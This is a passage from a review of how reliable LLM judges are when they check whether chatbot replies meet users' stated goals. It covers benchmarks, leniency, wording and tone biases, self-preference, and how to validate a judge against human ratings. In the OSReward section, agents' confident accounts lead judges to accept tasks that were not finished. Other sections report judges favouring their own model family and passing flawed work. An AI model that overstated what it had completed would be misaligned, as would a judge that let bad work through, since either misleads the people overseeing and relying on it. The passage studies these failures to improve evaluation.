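The most plausible reason is that MT-Bench limits how well any judge can score. Its human raters often disagreed with one another, and a judge cannot match all of them when they do, so a more capable judge can do only a little better. JudgeBench has correct answers, so a more capable judge scores higher.

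Stated goals can involve both questions of fact and questions of taste. Whether a letter explains a gap from 2022 to 2024 and gives the right reason is mostly a question of fact, so a good JudgeBench score is relevant evidence. Whether the letter's tone is plain is more like the questions in MT-Bench, and a kappa of 0.5 may be near the highest that people's ratings allow. A developer who picks a judge from a single ranking could easily pick the wrong one for half of the goals.

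Norman and colleagues also turned off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, to keep the comparison fair. The same models might do better with reasoning on, and newer models have since come out.

### Stable judges and people who agree

Disagreement among people can't explain every poor result. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) describes an experiment in which people agreed almost perfectly and two stable judges still gave very different scores. GPT-2, a small, old language model, wrote three replies to each of 100 questions. Nine people rated all 300 replies from 0 to 100. The two judges, both small models, scored each reply three times using a rubric that covered correctness, instruction following, completeness and clarity.

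| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human rating | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human rating, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average amount above the human rating, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The average correlation between two human raters was 0.97. LLaMA-3-8B's scores were more repeatable than the other judge's but further from the human ratings. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with the human ratings. A developer who checked only repeatability and agreement between judges would not have seen how far both judges were from the human ratings.

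Instruction following, with 60 replies, is the category closest to stated goals. The correlation with people's scores was 0.46 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's scores were closer to people's in this category than in any other, differing by 16 points on average. A correlation can be low because most of the replies deserve similar scores. These correlations are also uncertain by 0.2 or more in either direction. The judges gave one score for the whole rubric, so clarity and fluency could make up for a missed instruction.

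The mismatch is probably a different size for current judges, because both models are small and old, and GPT-2's replies were often only a few words long. Many of those replies may have been obvious failures, which would help explain why nine people agreed so closely. If so, the judges' high scores were a more serious error.

### Finding the faulty turn

In all these experiments, the judge assessed single answers or short exchanges. A judge of stated goals has to find a bad reply in a longer conversation, where most replies may be fine. *RankJudge* tests a similar task. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same document and puts a single flaw in one reply in one of them. The judge must pick the better conversation, find the flawed reply in the other and classify the flaw as one of seven types, which include evading the question, contradicting an earlier answer and forgetting an instruction.

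The right answer does not depend on human ratings, because GPT-5.5 decided where to put the flaw. In a second step, GPT-5.5 checked that the flaw was in the right place and that the other replies were sound. The researchers then read 120 pairs and found problems with 17, such as a second flaw or a flaw that fitted two types. They removed these pairs and the hardest 5% of the rest, which were the most likely to contain errors.

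A judge can pick the better conversation without finding the faulty reply in the other one. *RankJudge* reports the two success rates together for only one pair of conversations, about a company's annual report. The user had asked how the risks to the company's two business segments were connected, and the flawed reply listed relevant facts without explaining the connection. Of 21 judges, 17 (81%) picked the better conversation and 14 (67%) gave the right turn number. One of those 14, GPT-5.5, had picked the wrong conversation, so its turn number referred to a reply with no planted flaw. The other 13 (62% of all judges) found the faulty reply.

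For the full set of 652 pairs, the researchers report ratings for the judges and the pairs on a common scale. A judge gains rating points only by getting the conversation, turn and type all correct. Under the statistical model behind the ratings, the chance of this is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

The table applies this formula to a pair of median difficulty for each of two types of flaw: guessing what an ambiguous question means when the chatbot should ask, and refusing to answer a question that the document answers.

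| Judge | Rating | Failing to ask (pair's rating 1525) | Unnecessary refusal (pair's rating 849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1342 | 26% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

These are rough figures. According to *RankJudge*'s project page, the ratings are meaningful only as a ranking, and the researchers excluded pairs on which every judge was right or every judge was wrong. The low figures also understate how often weak judges found the faulty reply, because their most common mistake was to name the wrong type of flaw. The weakest judge overused the label "evasion" by about 42 percentage points. A weak judge of goals might overuse one label in the same way, for example by marking goals as ignored when the reply had contradicted them.

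Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th. The researchers tried four longer prompts, with additions such as decision rules and a list of diagnostic questions, but none made it as accurate as the older Claude Opus 4.6 with the original prompt. They suspect that the newer model spent too little time reasoning.

Judges also did better on conversations they had written themselves. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations, it rose from 11th to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. The researchers call this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a judge could not gain by favouring its own work. A model may more easily recognise a flaw that it would plant in the same way.

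#### One conversation at a time

The main test is easier than real use in one respect, because the prompt states that one conversation contains exactly one bad reply. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, the judges scored each conversation alone, from 1 to 10, without being told whether it had a flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the difference was less than 1 point. If those judges' scores are about as noisy as the ones in Yagubyan's experiment, a single score from them would be of very little use for telling whether a conversation is flawed.

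### Applying these figures to stated goals

Most of the figures so far concern general quality. Even in *RankJudge*, only some flaws resemble a missed goal. The closest is forgetting an instruction, as when a user asks the chatbot to skip the background and a later reply includes it. This flaw accounts for 79 of the 652 pairs. *RankJudge* deliberately leaves out word limits and other formatting rules because they are too easy to check, so it would have excluded the applicant's 250-word limit.

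MultiChallenge, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether chatbots keep following earlier instructions, provides better evidence that explicit requirements help. When Scale AI, which built it, gave judges the whole conversation and asked them to evaluate the final reply, their agreement with human raters was very low. Agreement became fair when the judges had a rubric written for each conversation. The company suspects that the judges failed without a rubric because they could not reliably do the tasks themselves. Gupta and Siegel later switched to a judge that agreed more closely with people and revised about 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous (*MultiChallenge Update*).

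A list of stated goals partly serves the same purpose as those rubrics, since the judge no longer has to work out what to look for. Judges may therefore agree with people more often about whether a reply serves a clear goal than about its overall quality. The advantage should be smaller for a vague goal such as "add more detail", and it depends on the list being accurate.

The results on repeatability probably carry over best, because they depend on how the model generates text as well as on what it is judging. But a user with several goals sees several verdicts at once, and small rates of change add up. If each verdict on the applicant's five goals had an independent 95% chance of staying the same in a second run, all five would stay the same only 77% of the time:

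0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

At 86% per verdict, the figure would be 47%. But the verdicts on her letter would not be equally uncertain. If a program counts the words, the verdict on length should never change, while the verdict on tone might change often.

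## Systematic errors: leniency, length and favouring related models

A judge might score plainness one point too high on average, with random noise on top. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in Yagubyan's experiment, averaging nine runs cuts it to 0.2 (0.6 / √9). The extra point remains because averaging doesn't cancel an error that always goes in the same direction.

Nine different judges are better than nine runs of one judge only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of k judges is worth, using ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors:

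effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate with a ρ of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the roughly 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.206 for ten other judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

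### Leniency

The most serious bias in a judge meant to catch missed goals is leniency. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured it on comments about 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments. Fourteen models wrote comments to help the students, then judged every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the roughly 6,000 comments from six of the models. About 7.5% of these were invalid because they made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't there.

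Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25%, so they passed more than three quarters of the bad comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity (53.5%) but the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). It was still better at telling good comments from bad. Its Youden's J was 0.37, compared with about 0.2 for a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity.

Jain and colleagues then tried to correct the bias by combining the judges. The right-hand column shows the largest gap between each method's estimate of a model's share of valid comments and the human figure.

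| Method | Bad comments caught | Largest error in the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Single judges | Under 25% for most | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 19.2% | 4.8 points |
| Veto by any 4 of the 14 | 30.9% | 2.8 points |
| Regression correction | No verdicts on single comments | 1.2 points |

The voting figures come from repaired data. About 10% of the judges' outputs were initially unusable, mostly because they did not match the comments they referred to. Before the repair, the majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points.

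The regression estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity along with each model's true share of valid comments. With human labels for five models, its estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points. Without any human labels, its estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. Because it corrects only averages, it can help a developer but can't show a user which reply missed her goal.

The veto does give a verdict on each comment, but most of its rejections would be wrong. It passed 95.5% of the good comments, so out of 100 comments it would reject about two bad ones and four good ones. If one vote were enough for a veto, the panel would catch more bad comments, but it could also reject up to 42% of the good ones and would still miss the 26% of bad comments that no judge caught.

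#### Accepting incomplete work

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied what lenient judges wrongly accept in *OSReward*. They collected 1,019 runs in which AI agents attempted tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agent failed in 57% of the runs.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of 27 judges, passing 91% of the successes and catching 89% of the failures. GPT-4o, a much older model, passed 97% of the successes and caught 69% of the failures. Accepting an incomplete task made up two-thirds of all errors and was the most common error for every judge. On 284 hard runs, most of which had divided human annotators, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 70% of the failures and GPT-4o caught only 17%.

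Sun and colleagues attribute this to judges relying on the agent's own account. When they removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the judge was run again. But a judge can legitimately use a record of actions as evidence, and removing only the thoughts changed 11.6% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. Advani's rewritten closing messages are more direct evidence that a confident claim can mislead a judge.

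In chat, a judge can read a whole cover letter but still accept incomplete work, for example by passing a letter that mentions the gap in employment without explaining it. The two-thirds figure does not carry over to chat, because it depends on how many runs failed. If 90 of 100 replies served the goal, a judge with Claude Opus 4.8's error rates would wrongly fail eight replies and wrongly pass one.

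Pooling judges helped little here too. A majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge, although on 99% of the runs at least one judge in the pool was right. More reasoning helped weak judges by a few points and strong ones hardly at all. Training was more promising. Sun and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of successful and failed runs, with extra training on failures that looked like successes. It passed 85% of the successes and caught 86% of the failures, so its errors were no longer mainly of one kind. They also suggest prompting judges to verify completion explicitly, but did not test this.

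### When judges are too strict

Whether a judge looks lenient depends partly on the human standard. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared models' verdicts on trivia answers with people's. GPT-4 rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of those that were too vague, and Llama 3 70B rejected 23% of the vague ones. One example of a vague answer lists the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which many people would accept.

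*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the opposite error, excessive strictness, in a judge that compared answers to legal questions with official ones. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%, which gives a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. Some of the answers it wrongly failed were accurate but short on detail, as "family reasons" is in the applicant's second letter. Human raters counted vague answers as right in this study but wrong in the trivia study, so the same judge could look strict in the legal study and lenient in the trivia one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found judges that scored work lower than people did, and lists overly literal reading as one possible cause.

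#### How the question is worded

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, appears to contradict the evidence of leniency. Acquiescence bias is people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks them. Braun gave five models about 7,600 questions on legal texts in English, German and Polish, each worded in five ways. The neutral wording offered a choice between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". The others required a yes or no:

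- Is this clause valid?
- Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In English, replacing the labels with the plain yes-or-no question led to 31% to 203% more answers that rejected the statement. Braun concludes that models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

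The published counts seem to fit better with a leaning towards rejecting the statement than with a leaning towards the word "no". When the question was whether the model disagreed, "no" meant accepting the statement, so a consistent model would have said "no" about as often as it chose the accepting label under the neutral wording. In English, GPT-4o chose that label 2,129 times but said "no" only 1,476 times, and the gap was larger for the other four models. All five said "yes" more often than "no". The neutral wording may also have produced too many acceptances, because it always listed the accepting label first.

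The wording of the question might explain why the studies' results differ. Jain and colleagues' judges chose between "valid" and "invalid", with the favourable label first, which resembles the wording that produced the most acceptances in Braun's experiment. A yes-or-no question about the same comments might have produced more rejections. But the tasks also differed, as Braun's models classified legal texts in one word, while the judges in the other studies assessed work that somebody presented as correct or finished. Neither group tried both kinds of wording on the same replies.

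A developer can easily check whether a judge is responding to a question's wording by asking both "Is the letter's tone plain?" and "Is the letter's tone inflated?" If the judge gives the same answer to both, the verdict needs a closer look, because the judge is probably responding to the wording, or else the letter is a borderline case.

Ratings also depend on what the judge is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three judges on explanations of why a system had refused someone's request. When asked whether the reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help the person succeed from those that would not (AUC 0.56 to 0.62). When the judges were asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, the AUC rose to 0.97, 0.92 and 0.67. A reason can be true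 without being the only obstacle, so the first question was partly the wrong one. But a specific question isn't always best. Compared with the second question, a rating of overall quality did almost as well for one judge, slightly better for another and much better for the weakest.

For the applicant's fourth goal, an evaluator could ask the judge whether the letter makes clear to an employer why she had no job from 2022 to 2024. This is closer to what she wants than asking whether the explanation is correct.

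#### Making a judge stricter

Checking one concrete thing at a time seems to reduce leniency. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge checked each answer for ten listed elements. It accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. Almost all its errors were still false acceptances, but its specificity of about 90% is far higher than any in *Beyond Consensus*. A clear stated goal is similar to one of these elements, but the result comes from only 13 questions and excludes 30 of the 210 answers because the judge's output was unusable.

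A more detailed prompt can also help. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, it reduced wrong passes to about half of all errors. But for Gemini 3.7 Flash, wrong passes stayed above 96% of errors with every prompt, so some judges may need to be replaced.

Some judges return a probability that an answer is correct, and the developer can then require a higher probability for a pass. This makes a judge stricter but no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), four judges passed between 18% and 55% of wrong answers to factual questions at the default threshold. For three of them to accept only 35% of all answers, the threshold had to rise to between 0.97 and 0.998. Most of the answers they then rejected were ones they had rated as probably correct.

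### Length and style

Judges have also had a reputation for favouring long answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tests whether this and other biases persist by comparing two judges from 2024 with five from 2026. Each judge chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the researchers altered an answer or the prompt. They also sent the original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed by chance. The table shows the remaining changes per 100 verdicts.

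| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | GPT-4o (2024) | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claiming that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Naming a famous model as the worse answer's author | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Rewriting one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
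| Adding an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |

The 2026 judges are much less sensitive to order, and claims about popularity or authorship hardly affect them. They penalize padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer more often when it was padded. Padding the better answer lowered the 2026 judges' median accuracy from 97% to 85%, although the prompt included an instruction not to let length influence them.

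Tone and citations have a much larger effect. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. Adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered median accuracy from 67% to 31%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%. The judges appear to penalise invented citations in either answer.

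Some of these changes may not be mistakes. In the padding and tone tests, both answers reached the right result and differed mainly in clarity, so a rewrite that made the better answer harder to follow may have made it the worse one. It may also be reasonable to distrust an invented citation. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people rate the altered answers, so they can't separate bias from good judgment.

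Other studies found different effects of length. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares only its main title with Thakur and colleagues' paper, tested five judges on answers lengthened with filler. Three preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five preferred a complete answer to one cut short. Developers therefore can't assume that length will bias their judge in a particular direction.

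The causes are uncertain because companies do not publish their training data. Older judges may have learned to favour length from human raters who rewarded thorough answers. If developers later trained their models to be concise, those models may now mark down other models' wordy answers.

All the tests in the table compare two answers, so they show which errors could occur when a judge checks one reply against one goal, but not how often. The risk depends on the goal. Emotional wording should affect a judge's verdict on whether the letter's tone is plain, but not its verdict on whether the letter explains the gap.

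A developer can test for this by taking letters whose correct verdicts are known and rewriting each in a different tone, without changing what it says about the gap. Lukassen and colleagues' results show why the set should include both good and bad letters. A judge that penalises emotional wording would look accurate if only the bad letters contained it.

### Favouring models from the same family

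A judge may also give higher scores to models from its own company. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 3,000 replies in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. A judge from each company then scored every reply from 0 to 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most lenient, with an average of 4.56, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at 4.05 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 3.67.

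Gemini scored its own family's replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, a gap that Keeman and Keeman call a self-preference premium. But Gemini also scored other companies' replies leniently. The overall averages give a rough estimate of how each judge scored the other companies' replies. The figures below are differences from the average of the other two judges.

| Judge | Replies from its own family | Replies from the other families |
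|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | about +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.12 | about 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | about −0.9 |

More than half of the extra score Gemini gave its own family is therefore general leniency, and about 0.4 points are specific to that family. By the same calculation, Claude favoured its own family by about 0.8 points, although it looks neutral in Keeman and Keeman's account. Neither figure proves favouritism. If Claude's replies were mostly good, all three judges would have scored them near the top of the scale, leaving little room for disagreement.

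Human ratings could settle this, but the study had only one psychologist, who had helped design the rubric and rated 173 of the replies used in the comparison. Those ratings do show that averaging the judges' scores can leave some leniency in the result. On empathy, the three judges differed from the psychologist by +0.59 (Gemini), +0.28 (GPT) and −0.25 (Claude), and their average was still 0.21 above the psychologist's. Giving Claude 60% of the weight reduced this gap to 0.01, but the improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers used the same psychologist's ratings to decide which judges to trust.

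The wider evidence that judges favour their own or related models is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human ratings to subtract real differences in quality and found no significant preference in any of three model families. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern either, and the preference in GAUGE was too weak to disrupt the ranking.

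Shared mistakes are a likely cause when a judge favours related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. This inflates the scores of weaker models and, in some cases, those of models from the same company. Shared mistakes would also explain why hiding models' names has so little effect, since a judge can make the same mistake as a model without recognising its writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews another possible cause, that judges prefer text that is more predictable to them.

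The obvious remedy for a judge favouring related models is to use one from another company, though it may share some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors* recommends checking each pairing of model and judge against known answers.

### Single verdicts and comparisons

Favouritism matters most when a developer compares chatbots. Suppose two chatbots each serve the user's goal in 80% of turns, and the judge passes 95% of the good replies from both. It passes 30% of the bad replies from one chatbot and 40% from the other, which belongs to its own family:

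other family: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%

own family: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84%

The two-point difference is an error large enough to reverse a close ranking. If the judge had passed 40% of the bad replies from both chatbots, it would have correctly ranked them as equal, because equal leniency favours neither chatbot.

Leniency is the larger problem for a user who sees only her own verdicts. The judge would pass three in ten replies that missed her goal even without favouritism, and four in ten with it.

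Users may often be in the second position, because a company that makes a chatbot can easily use the same model as the judge. The judge may then miss the same problems as the chatbot, although there is no ranking to distort. If the model treats "family reasons" as a full explanation of the gap, it may write the phrase as the chatbot and accept it as the judge. A judge from another company might reject the phrase, and the applicant might also object if she saw it quoted next to her goal.

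## Checking the judge against human ratings

The applicant may feel that "family reasons" doesn't explain her employment gap, while an outside rater accepts it. A developer testing a judge then has to decide whose rating counts as correct, and the judge's measured accuracy depends on that decision.

The applicant knows best what she meant by "plain" or "more detail". She is less reliable at judging whether the letter has fewer than 250 words, and she may overlook a missed goal because she likes the letter. Outside raters can apply one rubric to thousands of conversations, but they see only what she typed and have to guess the rest.

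### Ratings from the users themselves

PersTurnBench, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, shows how far a judge's ratings can be from users' own. The researchers recruited 115 Chinese speakers, many of them students, to plan recipes, gifts, trips and ways to learn a skill with a chatbot. Participants followed their real preferences. After each conversation, they rated every reply from 1 (very dissatisfied, not helpful) to 5 (very satisfied, no obvious better reply). For ratings of 3 or lower, they also chose a reason from a list of five.

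The main test of the judges covered 90 of these users and 6,474 replies. All the judges ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table uses weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement on the rating scale four times as much as a one-point disagreement. F1 combines the share of dissatisfied turns that a method finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

| Method | Weighted kappa with users' ratings | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
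|---|---|---|
| Five judges that knew nothing about the user | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Copying the user's rating of a similar past turn | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| A judge with a summary of the user's past ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Copying an old rating agreed with users better than any of the five generic judges did, even though this method ignores the new reply. This suggests that much of a judge's error comes from not knowing how a particular person uses the scale. The generic judges were also poor at finding dissatisfied turns. In the full data set, about 16% of the ratings were 3 or lower. If the test set had the same share, a program that called every turn dissatisfied would have an F1 of 0.27, higher than four of the five generic judges.

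#### The memory and the score calibration

The best judge received a summary that Wang and colleagues call a memory. A model writes it from the user's ratings of conversations about other kinds of task, so the memory for judging travel plans might be based on ratings of recipes and gifts. It records the user's average score and how often they gave each score. It also describes what separated their 3s from 4s and their 4s from 5s, what they require, and what format they prefer. The judge first decides whether the new reply is good enough for a 4, and only then whether it deserves a 5.

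The judge's scores can still be too high or too low overall, so the researchers adjust them afterwards. The simpler adjustment shifts a batch of scores until their average matches the user's past average:

adjusted score = judge's score + user's past average − judge's average for the batch

Suppose a user's past ratings average 3.8 and the judge's scores for a batch of new replies average 4.6. A score of 5 from the judge becomes 4.2, which rounds to 4. The second adjustment, which produced the 0.36, ranks the replies in the batch and assigns scores in the same proportions as the user's past ratings. If 20% of those ratings were 3 or lower, the bottom 20% of the new replies get a 3 or lower.

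Both adjustments assume that the user will be about as pleased as before. If the chatbot got much better, the adjusted scores would hide the improvement. Both also need a batch, so they couldn't be used for the applicant's first letter.

On a subset of 20 users, weighted kappa was 0.07 without the memory, 0.28 with it and 0.34 with either adjustment added. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, reached 0.42 with the memory and the second adjustment.

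#### Why 0.36 is low, and what it measures

Using a small model explains only part of the low agreement, because the stronger one did little better. The ratings also make high agreement difficult, since 84% were 4s or 5s and the difference between those two scores can be slight. The outside annotators who rated older dialogues for Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave mostly 3s. The chatbots and scales differed, so this doesn't prove that users are more generous, but a judge that matched one group's ratings could disagree sharply with the other's.

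We also don't know the highest score a judge could reach, because Wang and colleagues don't report having users rate the same reply twice. If a user's rating would change from one day to the next, no judge could match it reliably. Users also waited until the end of a conversation to rate all its replies, so a good or bad ending may have affected how they rated the earlier ones.

The users rated satisfaction, so a judge could be right about every stated goal and still miss many of the dissatisfied turns. Only one of the five listed reasons for dissatisfaction was a failure to satisfy the requirement. The others were too little detail, too little variety, a plan that wouldn't work in practice, and "other". The 0.36 is therefore better evidence about the choice of raters than about how accurately a judge would assess stated goals.

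### Asking users what they wanted and what they got

A developer who uses the applicant as the human standard has to ask her about her goals as well as her satisfaction. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that does something similar. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user fills in a form describing the exchange, its purpose and how it went, and adds a link to the conversation and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Researchers can then read the transcript alongside the user's account.

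In a two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 (from 25 students) had a usable transcript. Two researchers coded each conversation independently. They read the purpose and the outcome note before the transcript, and recorded a failure only if the note or the rating showed that the student's goal was not met. By this standard, 45 conversations (23%) failed, although the average rating was 4.19.

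One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 and called it helpful, but noted that it "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". According to Ojewale and colleagues, nothing in the transcript pointed to a failure, so an outside rater or a judge with only the transcript might have passed it. Another student complained that some writing "still sounded very AI". The complaint is valid, but the student may never have mentioned tone to the chatbot, and a judge of stated goals would be right to ignore it in that case.

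Users can also miss a chatbot's errors. Conversations in which the chatbot misinterpreted the request had an average rating of 2.80, compared with 3.57 for those with factual errors. The researchers suspect that users noticed only some of the factual errors, so the count of seven conversations with such errors is probably too low.

Participants chose which conversations to report, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students. Failed conversations had lower ratings than successful ones (3.02 against 4.54), partly because a low rating was one of the criteria for recording a failure.

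The form would need changes before it could test a judge of stated goals. Its purpose field was optional, and students filled it in after seeing the chatbot's answer, which could have influenced how they described what they had wanted. Each report also covers a whole conversation. A better form would show the applicant her current list of goals after each letter, ask her to correct it, and then ask about each goal separately, with "can't tell" as an option. Ojewale and colleagues suggest pairing voluntary reports with a random sample of conversations, which would also help here.

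For most goals, the fairest standard probably combines several sources. The applicant confirms what she meant, a program counts the words, and outside raters check whether the letter meets the goals as she explained them. Her own rating should decide how plain the letter must be and how much of her family life it should reveal.

### When raters disagree

If two raters disagree about the applicant's letter because one of them overlooked a sentence, that rater can look again. If they disagree because the rubric doesn't specify whether the greeting counts towards the word limit, the developer should fix the rubric and have the affected letters rated again. If the goal itself is vague, only the applicant can resolve the disagreement.

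Some disagreements remain after all of this. Two people can understand "family reasons" in the same way and still differ on whether it explains enough. Ojewale and colleagues' coders discussed every disagreement until they agreed. This is a good way to find oversights, but when coders have different standards, their eventual agreement may only show which of them was more persuasive.

The usual alternative is a majority vote, but it can hide what kind of errors a judge makes. Suppose that three raters assess each reply and a majority fails 100 of them. The raters are unanimous on 60 and split two to one on the other 40. Here are two judges that would both have a specificity of 60%:

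| | Clear failures caught | Disputed failures caught | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 60% |
| Judge B | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% |

Judge A catches 90% of the letters that everyone agrees are bad, and Judge B catches 60%. On letters that people disagree about, Judge A usually matches the minority view. Most users would still be better off with A, but a developer can see this only by keeping the individual ratings. Disputed replies should also be reported separately, because a judge's high confidence about them would exceed the certainty of the people who rated them.

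*Build an expert judge*, part of Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, recommends checking that human experts agree with each other before comparing them with a judge, and sets a target kappa of at least 0.61. A fixed target is hard to apply because kappa falls when bad replies are rare. Two raters who each make the right call on 95% of replies, with independent errors, have a kappa of 0.81 if half of the replies are bad, but only 0.45 if one in 20 is bad. A developer who saw the 0.45 might rewrite a rubric that was working well. It is better to measure agreement between raters on a set with plenty of bad replies.

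### A validation procedure

The check first requires enough failing replies. If the judge catches six of ten failing replies, its specificity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. If it catches 60 of 100, the interval is about 50% to 70%. If one reply in ten fails, raters would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen replies to find 100 failures.

It is tempting to save work by picking replies that the judge has already failed, but this distorts the results. Suppose that people rated all 1,000 replies in this invented case:

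| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say it serves the goal | 691 | 36 | 727 |
| People say it does not | 109 | 164 | 273 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge's sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 60%. Now suppose that the raters see only 100 of the replies it passed and 100 of those it failed. They would find about 14 bad replies in the first group and 82 in the second, so the judge would seem to have caught 82 of 96, or 85%. Its sensitivity would appear to be 83%. To undo the distortion, the developer has to weight the two groups. Each sampled pass stands for eight replies and each sampled fail for two:

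specificity = (82 × 2) / (82 × 2 + 14 × 8) = 164 / 276 ≈ 59%

Developers can also look for failures in ways that don't depend on the judge's verdict, such as picking conversations in which the user repeated a request. They can write bad replies on purpose too, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor an education company's chatbots for problems with safety, tone and teaching. At first, only 0.6% of their warnings were correct. The company softened the rubrics, changed some of the judge models and required several runs of a judge to agree before it raised a warning. This increased the share of correct warnings to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of severe failures. That test is appropriate if severe failures are the main worry, but it doesn't show how many milder failures, such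 as a slightly too formal letter, the revised judges now miss.

The raters should not see the judge's verdicts, which could sway them, or know which chatbot wrote the reply. At least two should rate each reply independently, and the developer should decide in advance how to settle disagreements. Raters need the same list of goals and the same conversation as the judge. If the list may be wrong, some raters should work from the conversation alone, because those who use the list will miss any goals it omits.

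A developer can't use the same replies both to improve the judge's prompt and to measure how good it is, because after 20 rounds of changes the prompt may fit the peculiarities of those replies. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* therefore recommends refining the judge on one set of human ratings and then testing it on new inputs.

The results should include sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, for each kind of goal. A judge could be excellent on facts and poor on tone, and a single combined figure would hide this. It also helps to report how often each verdict is right at the actual mix of good and bad replies because, as Russell's warnings show, a verdict can often be wrong when failures are rare.

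Some changes to the system make the old results obsolete, but not all of them require new ratings:

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Run the new judge on replies that people have already rated |
| The rubric | Have people rate the same replies again, then rerun the judge |
| The chatbot | Collect and rate new replies |
| What users ask for | Collect and rate new conversations |

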